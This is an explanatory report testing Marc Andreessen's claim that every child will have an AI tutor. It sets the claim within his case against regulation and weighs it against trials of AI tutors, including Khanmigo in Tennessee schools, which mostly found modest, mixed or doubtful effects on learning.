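# Marc Andreessen's claim that every child will have an AI tutor

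## What Andreessen claimed and what the claim is for

Marc Andreessen is an American software entrepreneur and investor. He co-founded Netscape, which made one of the first popular web browsers, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in young technology companies. His essays are widely read, and in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, the analyst Ben Thompson calls three of them seminal: "Why Software Is Eating the World", "It's Time to Build" and "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen published the last of these on 6 June 2023, about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

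The essay's list of benefits begins with a prediction that every child will have an AI tutor. An AI tutor here means software that teaches one learner through conversation by explaining, asking questions and giving feedback. It runs on a large language model, an AI system that is trained on large amounts of text and can answer questions and hold a conversation.

Many people in the industry expect something similar. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in September 2024 that children would have virtual tutors for any subject, in any language and at their own pace. Axios' *An AI tutor for every kid* (2024) reported that Sal Khan, who founded the online-lesson provider Khan Academy, shares that belief. It also noted that education companies had pursued personalized learning for decades with mixed results. Andreessen's wording is the strongest of the three, and he based a political argument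 on his claim.

### The prediction and its parts

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that "every child will have an AI tutor that is infinitely patient", and also infinitely compassionate, knowledgeable and helpful. He said the tutor would stay with the child through every stage of growing up and help the child reach full potential with "the machine version of infinite love". Prakash (2023) singled out this prediction in a report for Fortune the next day.

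Several predictions sit inside that passage, and some could come true while others fail:

- Every child gets a tutor. This depends on prices, devices, internet connections and the choices of schools and parents. It could come true with a mediocre product.
- The tutor's patience, compassion and knowledge have no limit. Nothing could meet that standard literally. A fair reading is that the tutor never tires of a question, answers kindly and gets the school curriculum right.
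- The tutor is there at every step of a child's development. For this to happen, children have to keep using it for years.
- The child's potential is maximized. This is the only part about results, and it is very strong, since it promises that children will learn as much as they possibly could. Trials can check something weaker: whether children with an AI tutor learn more than similar children without one.

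A remark from the following month shows that by "every step" Andreessen meant a single system that builds up knowledge of one child throughout childhood. He had taught his eight-year-old son to use ChatGPT, and Fortune (2023) reported that he expected his son's AI to have 12 years of experience with the boy by the time he was 20.

Andreessen made a parallel promise to adults: every person will have an AI assistant, coach, mentor, trainer, advisor and therapist, with the same unlimited virtues, through all of life's opportunities and difficulties. Scientists, artists, engineers, doctors and caregivers will have AI partners in their work, he said, and so will leaders, from chief executives to teachers. He thought the help to leaders might matter most of all, because their decisions affect so many other people. He listed the child's tutor first but did not claim that it was the largest benefit.

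The essay sets no date for any of this and cites no study of tutoring.

### How the tutor fits the essay's argument

The prediction is one link in a longer argument about how governments should treat AI, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Human intelligence makes life go better. Andreessen regards this as the best-supported finding in social science. He lists outcomes from school achievement and income to health, longevity and parenting, and he credits intelligence with raising living standards about 10,000-fold over 4,000 years.
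2. AI can augment human intelligence. Augmentation is his word for AI raising what people can do with the intelligence they already have, and he thinks ChatGPT and similar systems have begun the process.
3. AI will therefore improve all those outcomes. The tutor and the adult's assistant are his opening examples. Faster economic growth, new medicines, a golden age in the arts and fewer deaths in war come further down.
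4. AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. It is not alive and has no goals, so Andreessen calls the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a "category error".
5. Most of the other fears are mistaken too. Worries about harmful AI output, he argues, lead to censorship. Automation lowers prices, which leaves people with money to spend on other things and so creates new jobs. AI will not concentrate wealth, because its makers profit most by selling to everybody. He does accept that criminals and hostile governments will misuse AI, and he would answer them with existing criminal law and with AI built for defence.
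6. The real danger is going too slowly. China might come to dominate AI, so Western countries should push the technology into their economies and societies as fast as they can. Companies large and small should build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can", and open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify, should face no regulatory barriers at all.

The tutor belongs to step 3. It offers a benefit that nearly everyone wants, for people nearly everyone cares about, which makes delay look harmful. Andreessen concluded that the development and spread of AI is "a moral obligation" that people owe to themselves, their children and the future. The tutor has no bearing on whether AI could escape human control (step 4) or put people out of work (step 5).

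Andreessen supports the word "every" in step 5, the passage on inequality. There he argued that the largest market for any product is the whole world, so greedy companies cut prices until everyone can afford what they sell. He pointed to cars, radio, mobile phones and search engines, and to the chatbots that Microsoft and Google were already giving away. This is a serious argument about access, but it leaves open whether a child who has a tutor will use it or learn from it.

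In the same passage he named education, housing and health care as sectors where government does the most to keep out new technology. That helps to explain the condition he set just before the list of benefits, where he wrote that AI's progress "will accelerate very quickly from here – if we let it". On this view, children will get AI tutors only if governments, and the professions they protect, don't block them. Andreessen was more specific in a January 2024 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2024). He predicted that AI would transform education and that children would grow up with it as coach, mentor and tutor, but he feared that licensing rules and teachers' unions would get AI teaching outlawed.

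The condition ties the promise to policy, since it implies that any restriction on AI might deprive a child of a tutor. It also makes the prediction harder to refute. If most children in 2035 have no AI tutor, or have one and learn little from it, a defender can blame the rules. A fair test therefore has to use places where schools allowed AI tutors.

Andreessen told Thompson that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" about AI had reached Washington (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'…*). His firm introduced a follow-up conversation, *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (Andreessen and Casado, 2023), by describing the nearly 7,000-word essay as meant to dispel fears about AI and saying that the free market should decide the technology's future. Andreessen also has money at stake. His firm invested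 in 18 AI startups in 2022 and ten or more in 2023, according to a count by The Information that TIME cited. That is a reason to check his claim against evidence from people without such a stake, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

### Later versions of the claim

In October 2023 Andreessen expanded his case in a "Techno-Optimist Manifesto". Techno-optimism is the view that faster technological progress is the main source of human welfare and that nobody should hold it back. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) described the text as a denunciation of efforts to regulate technology, in bolder terms than Silicon Valley had heard for years. The manifesto also argues, much as he did with tutors, that because AI might save lives, pausing its development would allow preventable deaths.

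Eight days later, on 24 October, Andreessen made the claim to Congress. Senator Chuck Schumer and three colleagues were holding a series of closed meetings with experts on AI, and the second was about innovation. In his written statement, which Schumer's office published in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*, Andreessen repeated the tutor sentence word for word and asked the senators not to regulate on the basis of risks he considered "speculative". A lawmaker who takes the two points together is weighing a definite benefit to children against a conjectural harm. That comparison works only if the benefit is more certain than the harm, and in 2023 the tutor was also a forecast.

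Andreessen gave the fullest later version in January 2026, in the *Marc Andreessen* episode of Lenny's Podcast, a show for people who build technology products. The host, Lenny Rachitsky, asked him about raising children, and Andreessen separated two questions about education. The first is how a country should teach all its children, which he agreed takes some large system such as public schools. The second is how to do the best for a single child, and he thought people had known for centuries that the answer was one-on-one tutoring. He said royal families and aristocrats knew this, and gave the example of Aristotle tutoring Alexander the Great.

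Andreessen cited Bloom's "two sigma" effect as statistical support. The effect is named after a finding that the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom published in 1984. Andreessen said tutoring routinely raises results by two standard deviations, taking a child from the 50th percentile to the 99th. He explained that tutor and child work in a tight loop, which keeps the child at the edge of what he or she can do and provides immediate corrections. In his account, only the richest families could ever pay for this, but a child with a language model can now ask endless questions, request a simpler explanation and then ask for a quiz.

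By 2026 the prediction had supporting reasons that were missing from the essay, but they were about human tutors. Aristotle taught Alexander, and Bloom's students also had human tutors, so neither case can show what software does for a child.

The forecast had also become more modest. Andreessen spoke to Lenny's Podcast of an opportunity for parents "in many walks of life" who have a little time to give to it. He expected most children to keep attending ordinary schools, with AI tutoring added, and said this hybrid might be the broad answer. His examples were Khan Academy and Alpha School, a private school network that combines in-person staff with heavy use of AI tutoring. He did not mention infinite love. The pupil he described was already "super interested in something", and elsewhere in the conversation he said that AI makes good people very good at what they do and great people spectacularly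 great. If that is right, the keenest children may gain the most, which fits poorly with a promise to maximize the potential of every child.

His interviews from later in 2026 are even more general. The firm's summary of a May conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, Andreessen and Rogan (2026), *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, presents AI as a "universal layer of cognitive augmentation" and names education, along with medicine and software, as a field it is reshaping. In June he spoke to Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the summary of Andreessen and Girishankar (2026), *Beyond P(doom)*, he argued that AI could greatly widen access to expertise, and that regulation, policy choices and infrastructure often hold progress back more than technology does. The second argument repeats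 the condition he set three years earlier, "if we let it". He also had a formal role in advising on such policy by then, as *Beyond P(doom)* introduces him as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology.

### How to read the trials

Children who choose to use an AI tutor differ from those who don't. They may be keener, or further behind, or have parents with more time, and any of these could explain a difference in their marks. A randomized trial avoids this problem by choosing at random which students, classes or whole schools get the tutor. With enough of them, the groups with and without the tutor start out alike on average, so researchers can attribute later differences to the tutor.

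Some students who get access to an AI tutor will hardly use it. Andreessen's claim is about every child, so the number that matters is the effect of assignment, which is the average effect on all the students researchers assigned to the tutor, whether or not they used it. Suppose a quarter of the students in a trial use the tutor properly and gain 0.4 standard deviations each, while the rest ignore it and gain nothing. The effect of assignment is then 0.1 standard deviations. A company can truthfully advertise the 0.4, but a school system deciding whether to buy the tutor for everyone should expect something nearer 0.1, unless it can raise engagement, meaning how often and how seriously students use the tutor.

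It also matters whether students could use the AI during the test. Assisted performance is how well a student does with the AI, and unassisted learning is what the student can do afterwards without it. One can improve while the other gets worse. For example, a chatbot that hands over answers will improve a student's homework but may leave the student worse prepared for the exam. Andreessen's argument doesn't separate the two. Augmentation, in step 2, is about what people achieve with AI, so assisted performance counts as a success. But a tutor's job is to leave the pupil able to manage alone. Assisted performance may be most of what counts for an adult with a permanent AI assistant, but the claim about children needs evidence of unassisted learning.

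Trials use different tests, so researchers usually report gains in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. On a test with an SD of 100, a gain of 0.3 SD is 30 points. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain in SD can be converted into a percentile, the share of untutored students whom the average tutored student would outscore.

| Gain | Points on that test | An average student moves from the 50th percentile to about the |
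|---|---|---|
| 0.08 SD | 8 | 53rd |
| 0.3 SD | 30 | 62nd |
| 1 SD | 100 | 84th |
| 2 SD | 200 | 98th |

The table applies only to a student who starts at the 50th percentile. The same 0.3 SD gain moves a student from the 25th percentile to about the 35th. Andreessen's figure for Bloom is slightly high, since moving from the 50th percentile to the 99th takes a gain of about 2.3 SD.

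## Trials in which AI tutors raised or lowered learning

### Bloom's two standard deviations

Andreessen relies on a result from Bloom's 1984 essay "The 2 Sigma Problem" (sigma is the symbol for a standard deviation). Nearly all the data came from two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke. Von Hippel (2024), in Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring*, read their dissertations and found small but well-designed experiments, though he had expected weak student work.

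Anania and Burke taught probability to 4th and 5th graders and map-making to 8th graders for three weeks. They randomly assigned the children to ordinary whole-class lessons, "mastery learning" (whole-class lessons followed by quizzes and corrections), or a tutor instead of lessons. On the final test, the tutored children scored an average of two standard deviations higher than those in ordinary lessons.

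The tutored children had other advantages. Those who scored below 80 percent on a unit quiz in Anania's experiment, or below 90 percent in Burke's, went over their mistakes and took a new quiz. The whole-class group never got a second quiz. According to Burke, the extra work gave the tutored children about an hour more teaching a week. Their tutors, unlike the other teachers, had also trained in asking questions and correcting errors.

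Children in the mastery-learning group, who had quizzes and corrections but no tutor, scored about 1.1 SD above the whole-class group. That leaves roughly 0.9 SD of the tutored group's gain to credit to the tutors and their training.

Even 0.9 SD is high, partly because the children knew nothing about the topics beforehand and the test covered only what they had just studied. In 1982 Peter Cohen, James Kulik and Chen-Lin Kulik pooled 65 studies of tutoring and found an average effect of 0.84 SD on narrow tests written by each study's researchers, but only 0.27 SD on broad standardized tests. Anania and Burke's tutors therefore raised scores about as much as tutors usually do on narrow tests.

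The average effect across all 65 studies was 0.33 standard deviations (SD), and only one study, with 32 students, reached 2 SD. A 2020 review by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan covered 96 randomized studies and found an average of 0.37 SD, with no effect as large as 2 SD. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) gives roughly 0.3 SD, citing later work by Nickow's team.

The results of human tutoring also vary a great deal. Von Hippel describes private tutoring that four large school districts bought for disadvantaged students, who got about half an hour a week. Only Chicago's students gained, by 0.06 SD. Some Chicago high schools then turned to Saga Education, whose tutors saw two students at a time for 45 minutes a day. Maths scores rose by 0.16 to 0.37 SD, at a cost of $3,500 to $4,300 per student per year. An AI tutor that matched Saga's results for a few dollars would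 be a major achievement, but the gain would still be less than a fifth of Bloom's two standard deviations.

### Two trials in which students learned more

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, ran a trial in the fall of 2023 with 194 undergraduates in an introductory course. The trial covered two lessons, on surface tension and fluid flow. In the first week, one group went to class while the other worked through parallel material in their rooms with an AI tutor. The groups swapped the following week.

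The tutor ran on OpenAI's GPT. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave it the correct solutions and instructed it to keep replies to a few sentences, encourage students to try a problem first, and reveal one step at a time.

Students took a short test before and after each lesson. On the second test, students who used the tutor averaged 4.4 and those taught in class averaged 3.6. Harvard's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reported a preliminary finding that the tutored students gained about twice as much. Both groups had the same average on the first test, so a doubling implies a starting score near 2.8 and gains of roughly 1.6 and 0.8 points. In a later conference talk, Miller and Kestin described the gains as "approaching a standard deviation".

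This is a strong result because the tutor beat a well-taught class. Kestin's students work on problems together while he gives feedback, rather than listening to conventional lectures. But the test had the same features that inflated Bloom's figure. The material was new, the questions covered a single lesson, and students answered them immediately afterward. Nobody checked whether the advantage lasted. The researchers also scheduled the sessions and supervised them over Zoom, so the trial provides little evidence about whether students would use the tutor on their own.

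Kestin drew modest conclusions. He would use the tutor to introduce a topic before class, and he told The Hechinger Report that AI was not yet good at anything that required knowing a lot about a particular student, an ability that Andreessen's prediction depends on.

The trial in Ghana involved children and lasted much longer. It tested Rori, a maths tutor that works over WhatsApp on basic phones. Rori takes students through more than 500 short lessons with practice questions, and gives them a hint and then a worked solution if they get stuck. Language models let students reply in their own words, but the course follows a fixed curriculum, so Rori is more scripted than a chatbot like ChatGPT.

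In *Effective and Scalable Math Support* (2024), Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues randomly assigned five schools to use the AI math tutor Rori and six to a comparison group. Students with access used Rori for two 30-minute sessions a week during study hall, with a teacher present. Both groups took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. Students with Rori improved by 5.13 points and the others by 2.12, a difference of 0.36 standard deviations. Rori's running cost was about $5 per student.

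That is as good as the average for human tutoring, but several things make it less certain than it looks:

- Rori came on top of normal lessons, so its users also got an extra hour of maths a week. The trial can't separate the effect of the AI from the effect of the hour.
- The researchers assigned 11 schools but analysed the 477 students as if they had assigned each one separately. With so few schools, one unusually good head teacher could account for part of the gap.
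- The Rori schools lost about 100 of 336 students before the second test, and the others lost 60 of 301. Those who left had started nearly four points lower. Henkel and colleagues argue that this can't affect their result because they measured growth, but that holds only if the missing students would have grown at the same rate as the rest.
- Rising Academies, the school network that built Rori, runs the schools, and one of the researchers worked for it.

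The real effect could well be smaller than 0.36 SD. Even half of that would be good value at $5 a student.

### Two trials in which students did worse

The Turkish trial is the best evidence that an AI tutor can improve students' work while harming their learning. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial, which involved nearly a thousand maths students at a large high school in the fall of 2023. The students came from about fifty classrooms in grades 9 to 11, and the trial took four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*.

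During practice, one group of students had only their textbook and notes. Another had GPT Base, a plain chat window much like ChatGPT. The rest had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model, GPT-4, but had tutoring guardrails (design rules that make an AI tutor give hints and withhold answers). Teachers contributed to its instructions. All the students then took an exam on the material without AI.

| Group | Practice, compared with textbook only | Later exam without AI, compared with textbook only |
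|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | About the same |

The percentages compare average grades, so if the textbook group had averaged 60 on the exam, the GPT Base group would have averaged about 50. Bastani and colleagues concluded that students had used GPT Base as a "crutch", getting through the practice problems without learning to solve them. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reported that students with AI overestimated how much they had learned.

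GPT Tutor more than doubled students' practice grades, but their exam grades were no different from those of classmates who used a textbook. The guardrails removed the harm without helping students learn more maths. A school that judged the product by homework marks would have overestimated how much it taught.

Jing Liu and colleagues at the University of Maryland tested an AI tutor for a full semester in fall 2025. The tutor was a study assistant that the university had built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer questions using each course's materials. The provost asked for a trial before offering the assistant to all 40,000 students. The researchers sorted 30 instructors into groups that taught the same or similar courses, then randomly chose 15 of them to add the assistant to their classes (Barshay, 2026, *Same researcher, opposite results*). The trial included 2,379 undergraduates.

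*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring on Student Performance and Engagement* (October 2026) reported that, among sections of the same course, access to the AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 SD and participation on the course website, such as quizzes, assignments and discussion posts, by 0.90 SD. The abstract of a later version by Liu, Sweet and colleagues, *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, adds a weaker estimate for all courses together, a drop in grades of 0.29 SD that is statistically significant at the 10 percent level but not at the usual 5 percent. The estimated loss among students whose parents hadn't been to college was more than twice that among other students.

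These losses are large given how few students used the assistant. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15 percent of the students with access tried it, and about 40 percent of those had a single session. A few sessions with a chatbot can't plausibly explain the whole drop of 0.37 SD, because the students who used it would have had to lose an average of about 2.5 SD, more than Bloom's tutored children gained.

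If the drop is real, it must have reached students who never opened the assistant. Perhaps an official AI tool made students feel freer to use ChatGPT, which they already had. The drop could also be due to chance. Instructors differ in how they grade and how much they use the course website, and with 15 instructors in each group, a few strict graders could move the average. Bartanen, an education professor, thinks the data don't support many of the paper's main claims. The university's provost told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that there were no clear findings, and the university has put the wider launch on hold.

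The trial also provides little evidence about tutoring, because the assistant gave students answers by default. It could instead guide them towards an answer, but only two instructors had this tutoring mode on at the end of term. About 74 percent of requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and fewer than 1 percent asked for feedback on the student's own work. The Maryland trial is better evidence that students ignore an optional chatbot than that AI tutors lower grades. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of GenAI Tutors on Student Learning* (2026) reports a smaller trial of a similar assistant in a university marketing course, which had no significant effect.

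### What separates gains from losses

The four trials differed in several ways at once, which makes it hard to say why some went well.

| Trial | How the tutor helped | How students used it | Length | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | One step at a time | Scheduled and supervised | Two lessons | About double the gain |
| Ghana | Hint, then worked solution | Scheduled, teacher present | About seven months | +0.36 SD |
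| Turkey, GPT Base | Answers on request | In practice sessions | Four sessions | 17% lower |
| Turkey, GPT Tutor | Hints | In practice sessions | Four sessions | No difference |
| Maryland | Direct answers by default | Optional | One semester | −0.29 to −0.37 SD, doubtful |

The evidence on guardrails is the firmest, because Bastani and colleagues varied the tutor's design within a single trial and kept the model the same. Better models won't necessarily remove the need for guardrails. Newer chatbots make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, but a chatbot that solves every problem correctly would, if anything, make it easier for students to rely on it instead of learning.

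In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) gave some of 334 university students an AI tutor while they prepared for an exam with a reward for good results. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and students who could use it throughout did better than those who had to read on their own first. This result is compatible with the Turkish one, because the reading-first rule controlled when students got help, while the Turkish guardrails controlled what kind of help they got. Together, the results suggest that designers can't assume a stricter tutor is better.

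Supervision helped get students to use AI tutors, but it didn't ensure that they used them well. The Harvard and Ghana trials scheduled sessions with the tutor, so students used it. In Maryland, students could choose whether to use it, and most didn't. The Turkish students also had scheduled sessions, but those with GPT Base learned less. In Tennessee, middle schools built an AI tutor into daily remedial lessons, but students still seldom asked it for help. *When Does AI Help Most With Tutoring?*, which summarizes a research brief from Stanford University's SCALE Initiative, similarly reports that human oversight of AI tutors raised engagement but not achievement.

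The most impressive result came from the shortest trial. Students may try harder with something new, and a test straight after a lesson can't detect forgetting. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team, Google DeepMind and Eedi, 2025) compared tutoring by Google's LearnLM model with human tutoring in five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked the AI's messages before students saw them, and students corrected their misconceptions at least as well as with human tutors alone. But the researchers chose between AI and human help afresh for each session, so they couldn't measure the effect of months of AI tutoring either. The longest of these trials, in Ghana, lasted seven months, while Andreessen's claim covers an entire childhood.

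An AI tutor's effect on learning may depend most on what it replaces. Rori added an hour of practice to the week. GPT Base solved problems for students, sparing them the effort that makes practice useful. The Harvard tutor replaced a class, but students still had to attempt each step.

*AI works in education when it makes learning harder not easier*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, describes a trial in which AI chose each student's next problem based on what the student already knew. Scores rose by 0.15 SD on a handwritten final exam without AI, almost entirely because students spent more time and made more attempts. Liu's other 2026 study fits this pattern, though it can't establish a cause. Barshay reports that Arizona middle schoolers who solved at least two problems a week on Goblins, a maths site with an AI tutor, scored 0.11 SD higher than similar students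 who did less. Their teachers set the problems, so the AI supported work the children had to do anyway.

### What the Stanford reviews conclude

Much of the published research is poor, so pooling it is not a reliable way to settle whether AI tutors help students learn. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reported on an audit of 39 studies that pooled research on AI in education. All 39 had positive results, and the auditors found serious flaws that peer reviewers had missed.

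Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues (2026) were more selective in *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12*, a March 2026 review for the SCALE Initiative. They went through more than 800 papers and kept the 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 measured the effect of AI on students in American schools, and many involved adults or a single short session. In these studies, students did better on maths practice, programming and writing while they had the AI, but results were mixed once they lost it. Tools with guardrails looked more promising than general chatbots.

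An update by Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford SCALE had raised the count to 52 by November. It added papers published up to June 2026, so it leaves out the Maryland trial. Five of the new papers were about students in American schools, but the team still warns against applying the findings broadly to such schools. Meltzer (2026), in *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know*, read the update as better news for teachers than for students, because teachers save time and give better feedback with AI, while evidence that students learn more is harder to find.

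## Khanmigo in Tennessee schools: wide access and little use

Andreessen predicts that ordinary children will have an AI tutor beside them for years. The closest test so far took place in Hamilton County, Tennessee, where middle schools put an AI tutor called Khanmigo into remedial maths sessions for two school years.

Khan Academy, which had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, launched Khanmigo in March 2023, about three months before Andreessen's essay. The tutor gives students hints and questions instead of answers. Sal Khan argued for AI tutors in his 2024 book, *Brave New Words*, and John Bailey and John Warner took opposite sides on his case in *AI Tutors*. Bailey thought AI could succeed where earlier classroom technology had disappointed, partly because it could detect a student's frustration and respond with encouragement. Warner pointed to a century of failed teaching machines, from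 Sidney Pressey's "Automatic Teacher" in the 1920s to a personalized learning system that IBM abandoned in 2017 after five years of work.

### How the trial worked

Oreopoulos and Low ran the trial in 18 middle schools from 2024 to 2026. Schools in the district hold a daily session of 25 to 40 minutes for students who are behind in maths, usually in groups of four to eight with a teacher or specialist. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend the session practising on Khan Academy, with Khanmigo one click away. The other grades continued their usual remedial work. There were 28 grade groups with Khanmigo and 25 without. Every school had both kinds of group, so an unusually good head teacher would have helped both sides of the comparison.

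In 14 of the 18 schools, the grades without Khanmigo used other maths software, such as IXL or Zearn, often alongside worksheets and small-group teaching. Attendance was 94 percent in both groups. Any gain therefore came from using the session differently, whereas the students in Ghana had an extra hour of maths a week.

Oreopoulos and Low measured learning with MAP, a standardized test the district gives all its students each term. One weakness is that MAP scores also determine which exercises Khan Academy gives each student, so the practice may suit that test unusually well. Tennessee's state test doesn't determine the exercises. The researchers registered it in advance as an equally important outcome, but they are still waiting for final results.

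### What the students gained

Assignment had an effect of about 0.06 standard deviations per school year. The effect was 0.02 in the first year, which is indistinguishable from zero, and 0.08 in the second, or about three percentile points for an average student. Students practised more in the second year, averaging 10.8 hours, up from 5.7 in the first. That would explain the larger effect, though the difference between the two effects is small enough to be due to chance.

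Students who caught up left the remedial sessions, and 40 percent of those in the study had done so by the final term. Oreopoulos and Low kept them in the comparison because dropping the students who improved most would have made the programme look worse than it was. But including them lowers the average effect, because they were no longer getting the programme. The researchers estimated the effect of a full year of sessions by dividing the second-year effect by the share of the year that assigned students spent in the programme, about 60 percent. The result, 0.14 SD, is too high if students kept benefiting after they left.

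In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan called 0.14 the number to "anchor on". He has a point that 0.08 understates the effect of a full year. But 0.14 is the 0.08 result rescaled, with the same uncertainty, and he described it as a direct comparison of students who stayed in the programme throughout.

Khan Academy was good value on either figure. The licence cost about $15 per student per year, and the schools were already paying for the sessions and the staff. Intensive human tutoring usually achieves more but costs hundreds of times as much. A district could sensibly buy Khan Academy on the basis of these results, whether or not the AI contributed to them.

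### How little students used the tutor

For the second year, Oreopoulos and Low matched 563 students' messages to Khanmigo with records of the exercises they were doing. Nearly all of these students, 96 percent, messaged the tutor at least once. But the median student did so on only a third of the days they practised, and in only 17 percent of the exercise sessions that contained a mistake, which is when a tutor ought to be most useful. (An exercise session here runs from the start of one exercise to the start of the next.)

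Few of the messages showed a student thinking aloud about maths:

| What the student sent | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| A short answer to Khanmigo's question, with no explanation | 39.4% |
| A click on a suggested prompt, such as one asking for help checking an answer | 24.2% |
| A mathematical question or a step of reasoning | 14.5% |
| A minimal reply such as "idk", or a request for the answer | 12.6% |
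| Something off-task, such as a request for a joke | 9.3% |

The short answers are hard to interpret because Khanmigo teaches by asking questions. A student who types "48" may be cooperating fully, so the 14.5 percent could understate how much students were thinking. This doesn't change the more basic finding that most mistakes were not followed by any message.

In *Students didn't get answers from Khanmigo. They didn't want its questions, either*, Barshay (2026) reports that many students tried to get answers out of the tutor and largely stopped using it when it refused. That may be true of some students, but requests for answers are only part of a category that makes up an eighth of all messages, and the message counts can't show why a student stopped writing.

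Until late January 2026, students had to click an icon to open the chat. Khan Academy then made the chat open by itself soon after the page loaded. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students messaged the tutor or in how much they wrote when they did, so having to open the chat doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. Students still had to decide that they wanted help and work out what to ask.

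### Why the AI's share is unknown

Every student who got Khanmigo also got Khan Academy's exercises, set at their own level. The trial had no third group that got the exercises without the tutor, so its results can't separate the effects of the two.

Oreopoulos and Low instead compare their result with a 2026 study by Taryn Eames and colleagues, which estimated how much students gain from Khan Academy without AI. The average gain was 0.0047 SD per hour of practice in a year, rising to 0.0086 SD in the classrooms that were best at turning practice into mastered skills. At those rates, 10.8 hours of practice should raise scores by 0.05 to 0.09 SD. The Tennessee students gained 0.08 SD, so practice alone could account for the whole gain.

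The AI tutor may still have contributed something, because 0.08 is near the top of the range and Eames and colleagues found that weaker students usually gain less per hour. Oreopoulos and Low attribute the gain to structured, supervised sessions. They also found that among students with Khanmigo, those who mastered more skills scored higher, while the number of chats made no difference once they accounted for skills mastered. This is weaker evidence against the chats than it sounds, because if a chat helped a student master a skill, its benefit would be counted under skills mastered. The best reason to think the AI contributed little is that students rarely talked to it.

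### Khan's reply and the redesign

Khan had reached much the same view before the trial came out. *Why Sal Khan's AI revolution hasn't happened yet, according to Sal Khan* (Barnum, 2026) quotes him as saying that for many students Khanmigo was "a non-event". He compared it to a tutor who sits at the back of a classroom and waits for students to come over, which most won't do. Kristen DiCerbo, Khan Academy's chief learning officer, said in an interview republished by WSB-TV that the AI can respond only to what students ask, and that students aren't good at asking. Use is also low well beyond Tennessee, and Khan Academy's *Learning in the Open* puts the share of students with access who engage with Khanmigo at around 15 percent.

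But in *Khanmigo’s First Chapter Changed How I Think About AI*, Khan rejects the conclusion that AI tutoring has failed. He argues that the first version fell short because it was placed beside the exercises, and that students who did engage got what a human tutor would have given them. He also told Barshay that he didn't regret releasing it before knowing whether it worked, because it had done no harm and his organization had learned from it.

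Khan Academy has since rebuilt the product. The new Khanmigo offers little more than a hint before a student attempts a problem, then appears automatically after a wrong answer and goes through the problem with the student. Khan Academy also relaxed its rule against giving answers, so the tutor can be more direct once a student has made a mistake. According to its report *Built in the Open*, Khan Academy tried the new design with about 5,100 students in five districts in 2025–26 and planned to give it to all its partner districts in the summer of 2026. Teachers and administrators in the pilot were enthusiastic, but *Built in the Open* gives no test results or figures for how often students used the tutor.

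A second experiment in Hamilton County gives some support to the new approach. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues studied more than 6,000 middle-school students using a maths practice program, and randomly gave some of them an AI tutor within it. According to Chalkbeat, the AI appeared without students having to ask. Students with the tutor worked more slowly and attempted fewer questions, but got more of them right. A week later, without the AI, they did slightly better on similar problems. The clearest gain was among students who had to master each exercise before moving on, and even that gain was only marginally significant. Since the experiment lasted a single class period, it can't show whether students would keep cooperating with the tutor over a year or learn to click past it.

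### Use of other AI tutors

Young children learning to read used their AI tutor even less. *Access is Not Enough* (Robinson, Gormley and colleagues, 2026) reports two trials of the same AI literacy program, one with 174 children in after-school clubs and the other with 181 children during the school day. All the children had access to the AI and were supposed to get two 30-minute sessions a week. Some were randomly assigned a human helper, who encouraged them and fixed technical problems but didn't teach reading. The helpers were club staff in one district and middle-school students in the other.

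In the after-school clubs, children averaged about two minutes a week on the program without a helper and three with one. During school, the averages were about five minutes without a helper and ten with one. The program's supplier recommends 30 minutes a week. Between 40 and 50 percent of the children without a helper never used the program, and those who did tended to be stronger readers and were less likely to be in special education. The helpers made no detectable difference to reading scores, which is unsurprising given how little practice they added.

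This trial had no group without the AI, so we can't use it to judge whether the AI taught reading well. It is also less clear than in Tennessee that the children themselves chose not to use the tutor. Robinson suggested in Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* that teachers may have given them other things to do. In Tennessee, the students were at their screens doing maths but didn't use the tutor.

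Goblins, the maths site in Arizona, had more success. Half of the 6,000 middle schoolers solved at least two problems a week, a level of use associated with higher test scores, though it may not have caused them. Barshay contrasts this with the "five-percent problem", a rule of thumb that only about one student in 20 uses educational software as much as its makers recommend. Goblins let students talk aloud to a cartoon version of their own teacher in several languages. Jing Liu, who led the study, thinks this helped attract English learners and students with disabilities.

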